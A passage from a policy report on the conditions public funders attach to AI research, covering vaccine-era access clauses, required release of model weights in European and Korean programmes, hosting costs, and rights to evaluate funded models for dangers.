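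It is hard to say how often grantees keep this promise, because the foundation negotiates its larger agreements in private and many funded products never reach the market. In 2016 the foundation agreed to give Moderna up to $100 million for work on HIV and other infections, in return for certain non-exclusive licences. The agreement did not lead Moderna to share its COVID-19 technology.

### Two later US attempts

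In 2023 HHS added a price clause to a research contract with the drug company Regeneron. BARDA, an HHS agency, was giving Regeneron $326 million to develop an antibody to prevent COVID-19. Regeneron promised that, if it sold the product, the US list price would be no higher than the retail price in comparable markets abroad, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS announces details of partnership with Regeneron to develop life-saving monoclonal antibodies*.

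The promise covers only Americans, and Regeneron has some room to get around it. In deciding which foreign sales are comparable, it may consider "all relevant factors", including the size and timing of the order, Westfair Online reports. If it charged $2,000 in the United States and sold to a foreign government for $1,200, it could argue that the foreign sale did not count because the government had ordered in bulk. It could also raise the foreign price, which would honour the clause without helping any American. No one has been able to test the clause, because Regeneron does not appear to have brought the antibody to market.

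The government later won a wider concession from Regeneron without using research money. In April 2026 the company became the 17th drugmaker to agree to the Trump administration's most-favoured-nation pricing, according to PharmaSource's *Regeneron Closes MFN Deal; Offers Gene Therapy Free* (2026). The agreement covers Medicaid prices for Regeneron's current and future medicines. A government that buys drugs on a large scale may have more influence over prices as a customer than as a research funder.

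NIH dropped an earlier reasonable-pricing clause in 1995 and now takes a softer approach for inventions by its own scientists. Under a policy that NIH (2025) reissued in July 2025, any company that wants a licence to use them in a drug, vaccine or medical device must submit an access plan. The plan must explain how the company will promote affordability, availability, acceptability and sustainability, as far as it can on "commercially reasonable" terms. Once NIH approves the plan, it becomes part of the licence. If the company ignores it, NIH can negotiate changes, add a royalty, remove exclusivity or end the licence.

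The NIH policy requires the company to plan for access in the United States, while plans for poorer countries are optional. The public sees the plan only if NIH chooses to publish a version of it, within three months after regulators approve the product. The policy took effect on 1 October 2025, so it will be years before anyone can judge whether companies keep their plans. It doesn't cover patents that universities own, so it would not have applied to Xtandi.

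NIH improved the timing of the plan. It first proposed asking for the plan when a product entered its last major trial. Some commenters pointed out that companies settle the formulation and trial design before then, and both affect who can use the product. NIH now requires the plan with the licence application.

### Why a patent licence was not enough

Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, which in effect let any manufacturer use them for free. No factory in a poorer country began selling a copy of the vaccine, mainly because manufacturers lacked the know-how. Making an mRNA vaccine involves wrapping fragile genetic material in fatty particles of a consistent size, and patents do not contain all the information needed to do this reliably in large batches.

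In June 2021 WHO announced a programme in South Africa in which Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, would work out how to make an mRNA vaccine and then teach manufacturers in other countries. Moderna and Pfizer declined to help, so Afrigen and its university partners worked from published information. By February 2022 they had made a version of Moderna's vaccine in the laboratory, but they still had to scale up production and run human trials. WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, before the programme had an approved vaccine. The programme trained manufacturers in more than a dozen countries and moved on to other diseases.

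Patents still mattered, because Moderna's promise was temporary and a company thinking of building a factory had reason to worry about what would happen when it ended. But the programme lost most of its time working out what Moderna already knew.

Even companies that want to share know-how find it difficult. Moderna relied on outside manufacturers, including Lonza and Catalent, for its US production, with government help and funding. GAO still listed difficult technology transfer and workforce gaps among the main threats to vaccine production.

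Some licences include help for manufacturers. The Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), a public research body, licensed a COVID-19 vaccine technology through the Medicines Patent Pool, which passes licences on to manufacturers. According to DNDi, CSIC promised to supply materials at cost, transfer know-how from its own manufacturing partner, train engineers and advise on quality and regulation. CSIC could offer this because it controlled the technology. A funder that wants the same from a company has to negotiate it before the company finishes the work, and probably has to pay for it. CEPI urged the countries negotiating WHO's Pandemic Agreement to attach such conditions to public research money.

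Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but were still negotiating an annex in September 2026. Article 9.5 requires each party to have a policy on access terms in publicly funded research on pandemic products, and on publishing those terms. It lists licences for manufacturers in developing countries, affordable prices and access to technology only as examples, so a government could comply with a weak policy. The requirement on publication may be more useful. Britain's public funder of health research already has a clause in its global health contracts that lets it publish the whole contract, including later changes.

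### Terms that could work for AI

Like CEPI, funders of AI research can expect to have more bargaining power over some recipients than others. A university team that needs $3 million of public computing time will accept conditions that a company with billions of dollars in private capital would not. The team will also accept them more readily before the training run than two years later, when a spin-off has investors who expect exclusive rights.

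The duties then have to bind whoever takes over the model. Oxford's promises benefited patients because Oxford wrote them into its licence to AstraZeneca. In the earlier example of the drug-interaction model, the funder could have required the university to put similar terms in its spin-off's licence. Those terms might have capped the price for public hospitals, which would have made the tenfold increase a breach of contract.

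Such a cap also needs to name its beneficiaries. If a recipient promises only "broad access" to a model, no particular person has clear grounds to complain of being left out. A better term might give every public hospital in the country access at a stated price for three years, or give accredited researchers 50,000 free queries a month.

Know-how matters less for running a model than for making a vaccine, since the weights contain most of what the training produced. It matters more when someone has to update the model. New drugs come on the market every month, and a hospital group with the weights but no record of how the team chose and cleaned its data would struggle to add them to the model safely. CSIC's promise of training and technical advice would be a good template for this part of a grant.

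The funder also needs a fallback if the recipient fails. A step-in right could let the funder hand the model to another operator, but AI companies would probably resist this as vaccine companies do, especially if the funded product runs on their main commercial model. A right like CEPI's first right to fund may be easier to get. If a company wanted to close a service that hospitals rely on, the funder could pay to keep it running while the hospitals found a replacement. This right would not help if the company went bankrupt, so the funder would still want a deposited copy of the model.

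### Where the comparison fails

Vaccines and AI models place very different demands on a second producer:

| What the second producer needs | mRNA vaccine | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Licences to patents that several companies may hold | A licence to the weights, and to any model they build on |
| The technology | Process records, special materials and hands-on training | The weights, the program that runs them and notes on known faults |
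| Equipment | A certified factory | Enough processors, owned or rented |
| Approval | Trials and a regulator's decision | Often none, though medical uses may need it |
| Time | Often years | Often days |

Many of the vaccine terms dealt with a shortage. A right of first refusal on doses was valuable in 2021 because every dose that went to one country was unavailable to another. Model weights can be copied at almost no cost, so copies do not need to be rationed. The computing power to run the model can still be scarce, and a funder could ask for a reserved share of it in an emergency.

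Cost-plus pricing is also harder to apply to AI models than to vaccines, because most of a model's cost comes before anyone uses it, while most of a vaccine's production cost recurs with each dose. Suppose a company spends $5 million of its own money on a model, pays 0.2 cents per answer to run it, and expects to sell 100 million answers. If the contract allows the running cost plus 20%, the price is 0.24 cents per answer. If the company may also recover its $5 million, the cost per answer rises to 5.2 cents and the price to 6.24 cents, 26 times as much. A contract that sets the price at "cost plus 20%" without specifying which costs count could produce either price.

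The main difference from vaccines is that access to a model can be dangerous. A factory that learns to make a vaccine can do little harm with it, and if the factory breaks its licence, the owner and the regulator can usually see what it is selling. Someone who receives the weights of a capable model can remove its safeguards in private and pass copies on. For such a model, CEPI's requirement to transfer to "trusted partners" is a better guide than Moderna's promise to everyone. The funder could name a vetted operator to take over the model and serve hospitals through an interface, so that patients still benefit and the weights stay under control.

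Finally, models go out of date much faster than vaccines. Recipients in one EU clinical trials programme must keep their products affordable for four years after the project ends. That may be too short for a drug still in trials, but a language model will probably have been replaced several times by then. A funder could apply the requirement to whatever model the company sells for the same purpose, so that hospitals are not left with an obsolete version at a low price. The requirement would then cover later models that the company paid for itself, and the company would expect more money in return.

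## Required release of model weights

Some newer funding programmes pay for the training run itself, so they require teams to release the model's weights as well as papers, data and code. Their aims are as much industrial as scientific, since governments in Europe and South Korea want models that their own companies and public bodies can run without an American or Chinese supplier. The release terms for weights are mostly looser than those for papers.

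### Two European competitions

The European Commission launched the Large AI Grand Challenge for small and medium-sized companies in November 2023. The EU-funded project AI-BOOST ran the competition, and its call, *Large AI Grand Challenge*, offered each winner €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours (hours on one of the graphics processors that train AI models). At an assumed $2 an hour, the computing time was worth about $4 million, many times the cash.

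The competition drew 94 proposals. The four winners, announced in 2024, were Lingua Custodia of France, Textgain of Belgium, Unbabel of Portugal and Tilde of Latvia. *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that a fifth company, Multiverse Computing of Spain, received 800,000 hours on another machine. Each company had 12 months to train a model with at least 30 billion weights. It then had to release the model under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings. The website of LUMI, the supercomputer in Finland that hosted some of the work, says only that the winners "are expected to" do this.

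This was a weak condition, because a company could comply by publishing a paper about the training while keeping the model itself. Even if it released the model, the licence could bar businesses from using it. Software developers would not normally call that open source, since the usual definition forbids excluding commercial users. The terms suited companies that sell translation or financial software, because academics could study the models without competitors benefiting. DuPont's agreement with NIH over laboratory mice worked similarly.

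At least one winner did more than the rules required. In September 2025 Tilde released TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages, under a CC BY licence, which allows commercial use. The Commission does not appear to have published what the other companies chose. Neither CORDIS nor LUMI mentions a penalty for a winner that did nothing. The Commission had little to withhold, because it could not take back computing hours that a company had already used and the cash was only about 6% of the award's value.

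The second competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, opened on 13 February 2026 with a single prize of up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, for one year. CINECA, the Italian centre that runs the Leonardo supercomputer, summarises the terms in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). A company established and controlled in the EU must lead the project, and applicants need experience with models of more than 100 billion weights. The model must have at least 400 billion weights, comply with the EU's AI Act and follow open-science principles, "including open weights and architecture". The winner can no longer publish a paper instead of releasing the weights.

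The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) expects the models to be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* lists "broad community access" among the criteria. These announcements do not name a licence, a release date or a penalty for a winner that does not release its weights, and CINECA refers applicants to a separate guide for the full rules. A licence that barred commercial use might count as "open weights", but it would contradict the expectation that the models be available to businesses.

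In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The consortium includes two institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's applied research organisation. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) says the model will be "openly available" and cover all 24 official EU languages, but again names no licence. Domyn has experience at this scale; heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists its earlier models with 263 billion and 355 billion weights.

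Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, has promised more than the call requires. He told Reuters in June 2026 that the model would be fully open source and reproducible, and that companies and governments could run it on their own machines at no cost (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*). By October, the plan was to release a model with about 500 billion weights in 2027, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*).

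"Reproducible" is the hardest part of that promise to keep. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, notes that people often call a model open when its developer has shared only the weights. An outsider would also need the data to repeat the training. Domyn plans to gather data from governments and other institutions, some of which may not let it publish what they provide. The Commission's call covers only weights and architecture, so Domyn could probably meet it without releasing the data.

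### South Korea's contest

South Korea instead made openness one part of a contest that eliminates teams in rounds. The science ministry launched the programme in June 2025 to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many tasks. In August it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to share data, processors and other help worth 200 billion won (about $150 million).

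The ministry noted the teams' plans to let other companies use their models commercially, according to *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* in The Korea Times. The teams had drafted these policies themselves, so their licences differed. By the second evaluation in August 2026, NC AI and Naver Cloud were no longer in the project and Motif Technologies, a smaller company, had joined. All four remaining teams had posted their weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The licences and sizes below come from 서 (2026), *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*, a comparison on the Korean news site iNews24. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation*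 (2026).

| Team and model | Weights (billions) | May other companies use it commercially? | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, Motif 3 | 314 | Only with written permission | 47 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 250 | Yes, if they display the Solar name | 37 |
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 688 | Yes | 35 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 | Yes | 31 |

The model with the best score had the most restrictive licence, though four models are too few to show a pattern. LG used its own licence in the first round and switched to Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, in the second.

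Motif was narrowly eliminated, apparently because users rated its model lower and not because of its licence. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and user ratings for 25 (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). Openness had no score of its own. An open licence could have helped with the 15 expert points for wider impact and planned contributions, but a team with a restrictive licence could have made up the points in other categories.

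The rounds still gave the ministry more leverage than the Commission had in 2024. A Korean team that kept its weights secret would have risked losing the next round's support, which rose from 768 processors to about 1,000 for each remaining team. The Commission gave its winners all their computing hours in one award.

### The dispute over reused weights

Naver Cloud was the favourite of many observers but lost its place in January 2026 because its model used open-source encoders developed elsewhere, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. Encoders are the components that turn images and recordings into numbers the language model can process.

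The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that the ministry let teams use open-source tools but required them to train their models from newly initialised weights. The models also had to be free of outside licensing restrictions. The ministry had no objection to the licences on Naver's encoders, but it disqualified the team for not training the encoders' weights itself. Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply.

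The rule has some merit. A team that has trained every component knows how to repair or replace each one, and the programme was meant to build that ability as well as a product. A government also can't be sure that a foreign company will keep publishing new versions of an encoder under the same terms.

The rule is hard to reconcile with the programme's aim of openness, because the ministry wanted other companies to build on the teams' weights yet eliminated a team for building on someone else's. If every publicly funded project had to start from zero, the public would pay repeatedly for the same components. A narrower condition could require a team to disclose each reused component, show that the component's licence allows release, and prove that the team could train a replacement. That would protect a model's users without making every team spend computing time on an encoder that already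 exists.

### From grants to shares

At the August evaluation, the programme was well short of its original goal of reaching 95% of the performance of the leading global models. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that this required a score above 57 on the index. Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 63, Motif scored 47, and the best of the three survivors scored 37, about 59% of Claude Opus's score.

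The ministry then reviewed the whole programme. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes an industry official who urged the government to link any new project to the work companies had already done. In October the ministry announced that the contest would continue but focus more on particular industries, and that a separate frontier project would begin in 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports a planned investment of 4.7 trillion won, more than 23 times the original support, with 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 processors and the rest for training data. Companies would have to match the investment with private money.

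The government will buy shares this time, so that the public can receive part of the returns. The science minister gave parliament a second reason, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026). The original idea was to give the frontier project to the contest's two finalists. With ten times as many processors at stake, the ministry feared accusations of favouritism, so it chose an open call and switched from grants to equity.

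Government shareholding may make it harder to require release, because the state gains when the company sells access to its model, and the company has less to sell if anyone can download it. Some software companies make money from hosting and support for open products, so earning a return and releasing the model can be compatible. But the government would have to decide in advance whether it wanted its return through dividends or through free use. In October 2026 the ministry had not settled the project's structure or selection criteria. According to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, its vice minister was aiming for a model close to China's best open ones because he thought competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic.

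### Projects that chose openness themselves

Some developers wanted to release their models, so the funder did not have to require it. The first large example was BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. BigScience, a one-year workshop of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released it in July 2022. French research agencies contributed an estimated €3 million of computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. The researchers published the weights, the code and a log of the training run, but their licence prohibited certain harmful uses, so BLOOM was not strictly open source.

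Switzerland's Apertus is closer to a fully open model. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights under the Apache 2.0 licence in September 2025. They also published the training code, the methods for rebuilding the dataset and copies of the model from different stages of training. They left websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling out of the training data, which made it easier to be open about the data.

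In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million for a project led by Ai2, the non-profit that makes OLMo, with $75 million to come from the foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. The money was for fully open models that scientists could use and study. Ai2 had already been publishing its data and code for more than a year, so the award funded an existing practice. OpenEuroLLM, a European project, similarly promises a series of models with data, documentation, training code and test results.

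These cases suggest that a funder can get full openness without much enforcement by choosing recipients that already practise it. But the recipients here were universities, non-profits and research consortia. A funder that wants a commercial product may have fewer such recipients to choose from.

### A German programme for new companies

SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is funding AI research for a different public benefit. Its Next Frontier AI Challenge offers €125 million over 24 months to create up to three European AI laboratories. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* (2026) reports that applicants are meant to find the next technical approach rather than catch up with OpenAI, and that the winners could receive up to €1 billion in further funding.

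SPRIND sets out three funding stages. Up to ten teams receive up to €3 million each, up to six receive up to €8 million more, and up to three receive up to €15.5 million. A jury of researchers, investors and former staff of leading AI companies decides who advances. SPRIND does not take shares. It wants the finalists to raise large private funding rounds and become major technology companies, so the public would benefit mainly through jobs, taxes and a domestic supplier.

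This approach avoids asking a young company to give away what it hopes to sell. But the benefit depends on the company succeeding and staying in Europe. If a winner fails, the public may have nothing to reuse, and a foreign company that buys a winner may move the work abroad.

### The six parts compared

The programmes differ most in what they require and how they could enforce it.

| Programme | Trigger | Coverage | Duty | Beneficiaries | Timing | Enforcement |
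|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Large AI Grand Challenge, 2023–24 | Winning the competition | The model trained with the award | Release the weights or publish findings | Non-commercial users, or readers of the findings | After 12 months | No penalty in the announcements |
| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge, 2026 | Winning the competition | A model of at least 400 billion weights | Open weights and architecture | Public bodies, scientists and businesses | No date in the announcements; Domyn plans 2027 | No penalty in the announcements |
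| South Korea's foundation model contest, 2025 onwards | Selection as a team | The models built for each round | Follow the team's own openness policy | Depends on the licence | Teams released before the August 2026 evaluation | Elimination, though openness has no separate score |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Public funding and computing time | Weights, code and methods for rebuilding the data | Full release, by the universities' own choice | Anyone | September 2025 | Little needed, since the builders chose the terms |
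| US award to Ai2, 2025 | The award | Models, data, code and documentation | Fully open release | Scientists and the public | During the project | The foundation's usual grant remedies |
| SPRIND's Next Frontier AI, 2026 | Selection by a jury | The team's research | Show enough progress to advance | The new companies, and Europe's economy through them | End of each stage | No further funding |

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge calls for the largest release by a company, but its announcements leave out the details a court or an official would need to enforce it. A better clause would name the licence, require release within a set period after training ends, such as 60 days, and withhold some computing time until the team deposits an early version of the model.

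### Performance and use

Publicly funded models have tended to trail the best commercial ones, and new models can overtake them quickly. Meta introduced its first Llama models seven months after BLOOM's release. The largest had 65 billion weights, a little over a third as many as BLOOM, but did better on standard English tests. Apertus did well among fully open models, especially in languages other than English, but its makers did not present it as a rival to the strongest closed systems.

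Whether people use a model depends only partly on its test scores. Motif led the Korean contest on the index but did worse with users. Upstage received credit for connecting its model to services such as the web portal Daum, and SK Telecom's model already runs in large commercial services. Money Today reports that SK Telecom has also supplied an earlier version for defence use. These examples show that some organisations have adopted the models, but not how many people rely on them or whether they would have chosen them without government support.

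The Korean government is also creating demand for the models it funds by planning a free general-purpose AI service for everyone in the country. *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* (박, 2026) reports that operators must use Korean models for at least 80% of the service. Bidders score higher for a larger Korean share and may use foreign models only where no Korean one will do. The service would give the funded models millions of potential users, but the number of users would be weak evidence of the models' quality.

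Developers cite download counts most often, but these are a poor guide to how many people a model serves. A single company can download the same model hundreds of times in automated tests, while a hospital that serves thousands of patients may download it once. Funders could learn more by asking recipients to report known deployments and surveying the public bodies the model was meant to help.

Publicly funded models may not be widely used, because they compete with other free models. Marchandon notes that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba dominate open models. *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (Tech.eu, 2026), which covers a report by the non-profit Mozilla, describes open models as gaining ground in cost, capability and adoption. A company can therefore choose the best free model regardless of who funded it. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy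 casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes a Korea University professor who expects Korean companies and public institutions to drop the national foundation model if the frontier project produces a better one.

Sharka sees a similar problem in Europe. According to 葉, he said that European AI needs more investment and that it is hard to persuade European companies to adopt European systems. Releasing EUROPA will add little unless it has some advantage over a Chinese model that is already free. It might be better at Maltese or Estonian, or give a bank clearer records of the training data.

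### The case for "public money, public AI"

In 2017 the Free Software Foundation Europe launched the "Public Money? Public Code!" campaign, which argues that taxpayer-funded software developed for the public sector should be free for anyone to use and modify. Supporters of public AI apply the same principle to models. They argue that the public should not pay twice and that one person's use of a model does not diminish it for others. Weights also provide benefits that a free paper or a discount would not.

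One argument for requiring release is that users can keep running a model even if its developer changes the price, closes the service or has to obey another government. European concern about losing access grew in 2026, when the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. A ministry that has downloaded the weights does not need a foreign company's continued permission, though it may still depend on foreign processors.

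The second is control over data. Marchandon reports that Italy and Czechia have restricted the remote use of DeepSeek's models but allow copies that run on local machines. A public office that runs a local copy does not have to send its documents to the developer.

Open weights also let researchers check claims about a model and adapt it for users whom companies neglect. A university in Latvia can fine-tune TildeOpen on legal documents without Tilde's permission and publish the result. A developer that sells access only through an interface might not consider such a small market worth the effort.

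Some supporters of public AI think release alone is not enough. In a 2024 paper on public AI, Mozilla also called for development that serves public needs and for products that people can readily use. The disagreement with critics is therefore partly about priorities. Most critics do not object to publishing a harmless model, but they question whether release deserves the money and attention it gets compared with running a useful service.

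### Hosting, data and upkeep

The strongest practical criticism is that a file of weights is useless to most people. At the same estimate of two bytes per weight, K-EXAONE 2.0 needs 1,500 gigabytes of memory, or at least 19 processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per processor, running them all year would cost about $333,000. Like the other Korean finalists, the model uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights, here 37 billion of 750 billion, process each piece of text. This saves computation, but the machines usually still have to keep all the weights in memory.

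If a hospital group asked such a model 10 million questions a year, the processors would cost about 3.3 cents per question. If ten similar groups shared one copy and it could handle all their questions, the cost would fall to a third of a cent. Some users can also halve the memory needed by storing the weights less precisely, with some loss of quality. But a small organisation will usually do better with a shared service than with its own copy.

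Supporters can reply that release makes such a service possible. Any company may host the model, and competition should keep the price close to the cost. This works when enough people want the model. A company may see no profit in hosting one for a language with a million speakers, so the funder might have to pay for the hosting. The Swiss universities planned for hosting when they launched Apertus. The telecoms company Swisscom offered it to Swiss businesses, and the non-profit Public AI Inference Utility offered it to people elsewhere.

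Sharka argues that Europe already has what it needs because training a frontier model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of users. He is probably right about training, but his comparison also shows how expensive a serious public service could be. EuroHPC JU (2026) oversees 19 "AI factories" that offer free support to small companies and could help them adapt EUROPA. But supercomputers usually queue jobs and close for maintenance, so they would not suit a hospital that needs answers at any hour.

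A funder could still set aside a modest budget for hosting. Running one copy of a 500-billion-weight model for a year would take at least 13 processors, or about 114,000 processor-hours. That is less than 6% of the hours each of the four main winners received in 2024. The funder could start with one copy and add more as demand grew.

Someone who has a model's weights without its training data can adapt the model but can't easily find out why it makes a particular mistake. Suppose a hospital notices that a model often gives the wrong dose for children. If the developer published the data, a researcher could check whether the training text contained an outdated guideline and remove it before the next training run. With weights alone, the hospital could fine-tune the model on correct answers and hope that no similar mistakes remained. This makes Apertus, with its full release, more useful to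 researchers than a larger model whose data are secret, even if the larger model scores better.

Models also need upkeep after release. BigScience was a temporary workshop, and no team had the job of replacing BLOOM every year as better models appeared. The makers of Apertus planned for some maintenance and advised users to download an updated filter every six months. The filter removes personal information from the model's answers if people have asked to have it deleted. Someone has to receive those requests and update the filter for as long as people use the model.

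Funders usually pay for the training run and treat release as the end of the project. They could instead require a named organisation to host the model for two or three years, fix serious faults and publish what it learned about them. The recipient would need money for this, perhaps a tenth of the award, and the funder should say who takes over afterwards. The host could also withdraw its own service if someone found a dangerous fault.

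## Evaluation rights and the terms of AI safety grants

A host can withdraw a dangerous model only after someone has found the danger. An evaluation right lets a funder or an outside tester test the model for dangers while the recipient keeps the weights.

### What the right has to specify

If an agreement only allows the funder to "evaluate the model", the recipient can decide what the tester sees and when, so the agreement needs to name the versions it covers. A developer usually has several, such as one fresh from training that answers almost anything, one that refuses dangerous requests, and a product with extra filters. Testing the product shows how it behaves today, but not what the model could do for someone who removed its safeguards. The recipient could also pass the test with one set of weights and release another. To prevent this, the recipient could give the tester a digital fingerprint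 of the tested weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.

The agreement also has to set the depth of access:

| Access | What a tester can learn | What the recipient risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | How the model answers, and how often it fails | Someone training a rival model on the answers |
| Internal records | What the developer's own tests and incident reports found | A leak of trade secrets |
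| Weights | What the model can do after further training, and something of how it reaches its answers | Theft of the model |

The number of questions matters too. Suppose the drug-interaction model from the earlier example gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 questions. With 1,000 random questions, the tester has only about a 10% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.9999^1,000). Raising that to 95% takes about 30,000 questions. At 0.2 cents per answer, these would cost the recipient $60, but a pharmacist who took a minute to check each answer would need 500 hours. A tester with the weights can search for inputs that cause bad answers instead of relying on random questions.

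If the recipient plans to publish the weights, evaluators must test the model before publication. A hosted model needs further tests after release because its developer keeps changing it. The agreement should also guarantee a minimum period for testing, since a few days may be enough to run an existing set of questions but not to design new ones for an unfamiliar ability.

The tester could be a government institute, a university or a paid auditor. An auditor that the recipient chooses and pays has a reason to please the recipient, so the funder should choose the auditor and pay its fee from the award.

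Grant recipients will probably want to approve anything a tester publishes. They can fairly ask to remove trade secrets, and nobody should publish the exact questions that got past a safeguard until the developer has fixed the safeguard. But the tester should always be allowed to disclose that the test took place and whether the model passed.

Finally, the agreement has to set out what happens after a bad result. The funder in the drug-interaction example could require the university to correct and resubmit the model, and could withhold the last $200,000 until it passed. If the grant also required open weights, the agreement could replace that duty with structured access after a failed test. As with a price cap, the university would have to write these terms into its spin-off's licence.

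### How governments get access now

Governments already test some of the most capable models, mostly with the developers' consent. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, does this testing and has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The tests focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Neither body has the legal power to stop a release.

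President Trump created another route by executive order on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order focuses on hacking ability, which officials measure with classified tests. It also rules out mandatory licensing, in a clause that the law firm Taft quotes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

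Later that month the arrangement began to look less voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited for approval before releasing it broadly in July. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects that the president now decides which models are released, under rules that are not public.

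The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy about this. A company that did not attend the White House meeting can't easily find out whether its next model will be covered.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by six companies, relies on auditors instead of government testers. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its main elements as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Reuters, the White House said in December that the companies would hire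 outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start without a common standard.

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model even if the developer objects. The office can do this when the developer's documents don't settle whether the model complies with the Act, or when it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't apply to research on models not yet on the market, so it might never cover a university's publicly funded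 model.

| Route | Can the developer refuse? | Who tests? | What can follow a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | Yes | Institute staff | The developer decides |
| US framework of 2026 | Yes, on paper | The government | The framework is not public, but officials have delayed a release |
| White House accord | Yes | Auditors that the companies hire | The company's board decides |
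| EU AI Act | No | The AI Office or its experts | Restriction, withdrawal or a fine |

### Evaluation as a term of funding

None of these routes depends on public money, and no major funder appears to include a right to test models in its standard research terms, though some programmes come close. South Korea's science ministry tested every team's model before deciding who would get more processors, but it tested for performance and usefulness, not danger. The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge requires its winner to comply with the AI Act, so the AI Office could examine the model once it is on the market. Horizon Europe gives EU institutions free access to a project's results for making policy. A trained model is a result, so the Commission could arguably ask to test one, though the clause does not mention testing.

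Governments could also make evaluation a condition of buying a model. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* proposes tests for severe risks, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would apparently link government purchases to meeting the requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that these requirements depend on earlier steps the blueprint doesn't spell out. A funder would face the same problem, because it can't refuse the last payment over a failed test until someone has agreed on the test.

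Britain seems the most likely place to find an evaluation clause in a grant, because its AI Security Institute both tests models and funds safety research.

### The Alignment Project's grant agreement

The institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend and on controlling those that do not. Its first round provided over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round in summer 2026, but the institute's web page for the programme, *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

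DSIT, the science department, has published the standard agreement for the projects it funds. Other members of the coalition may use different terms. Recipients typically can't negotiate the agreement, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

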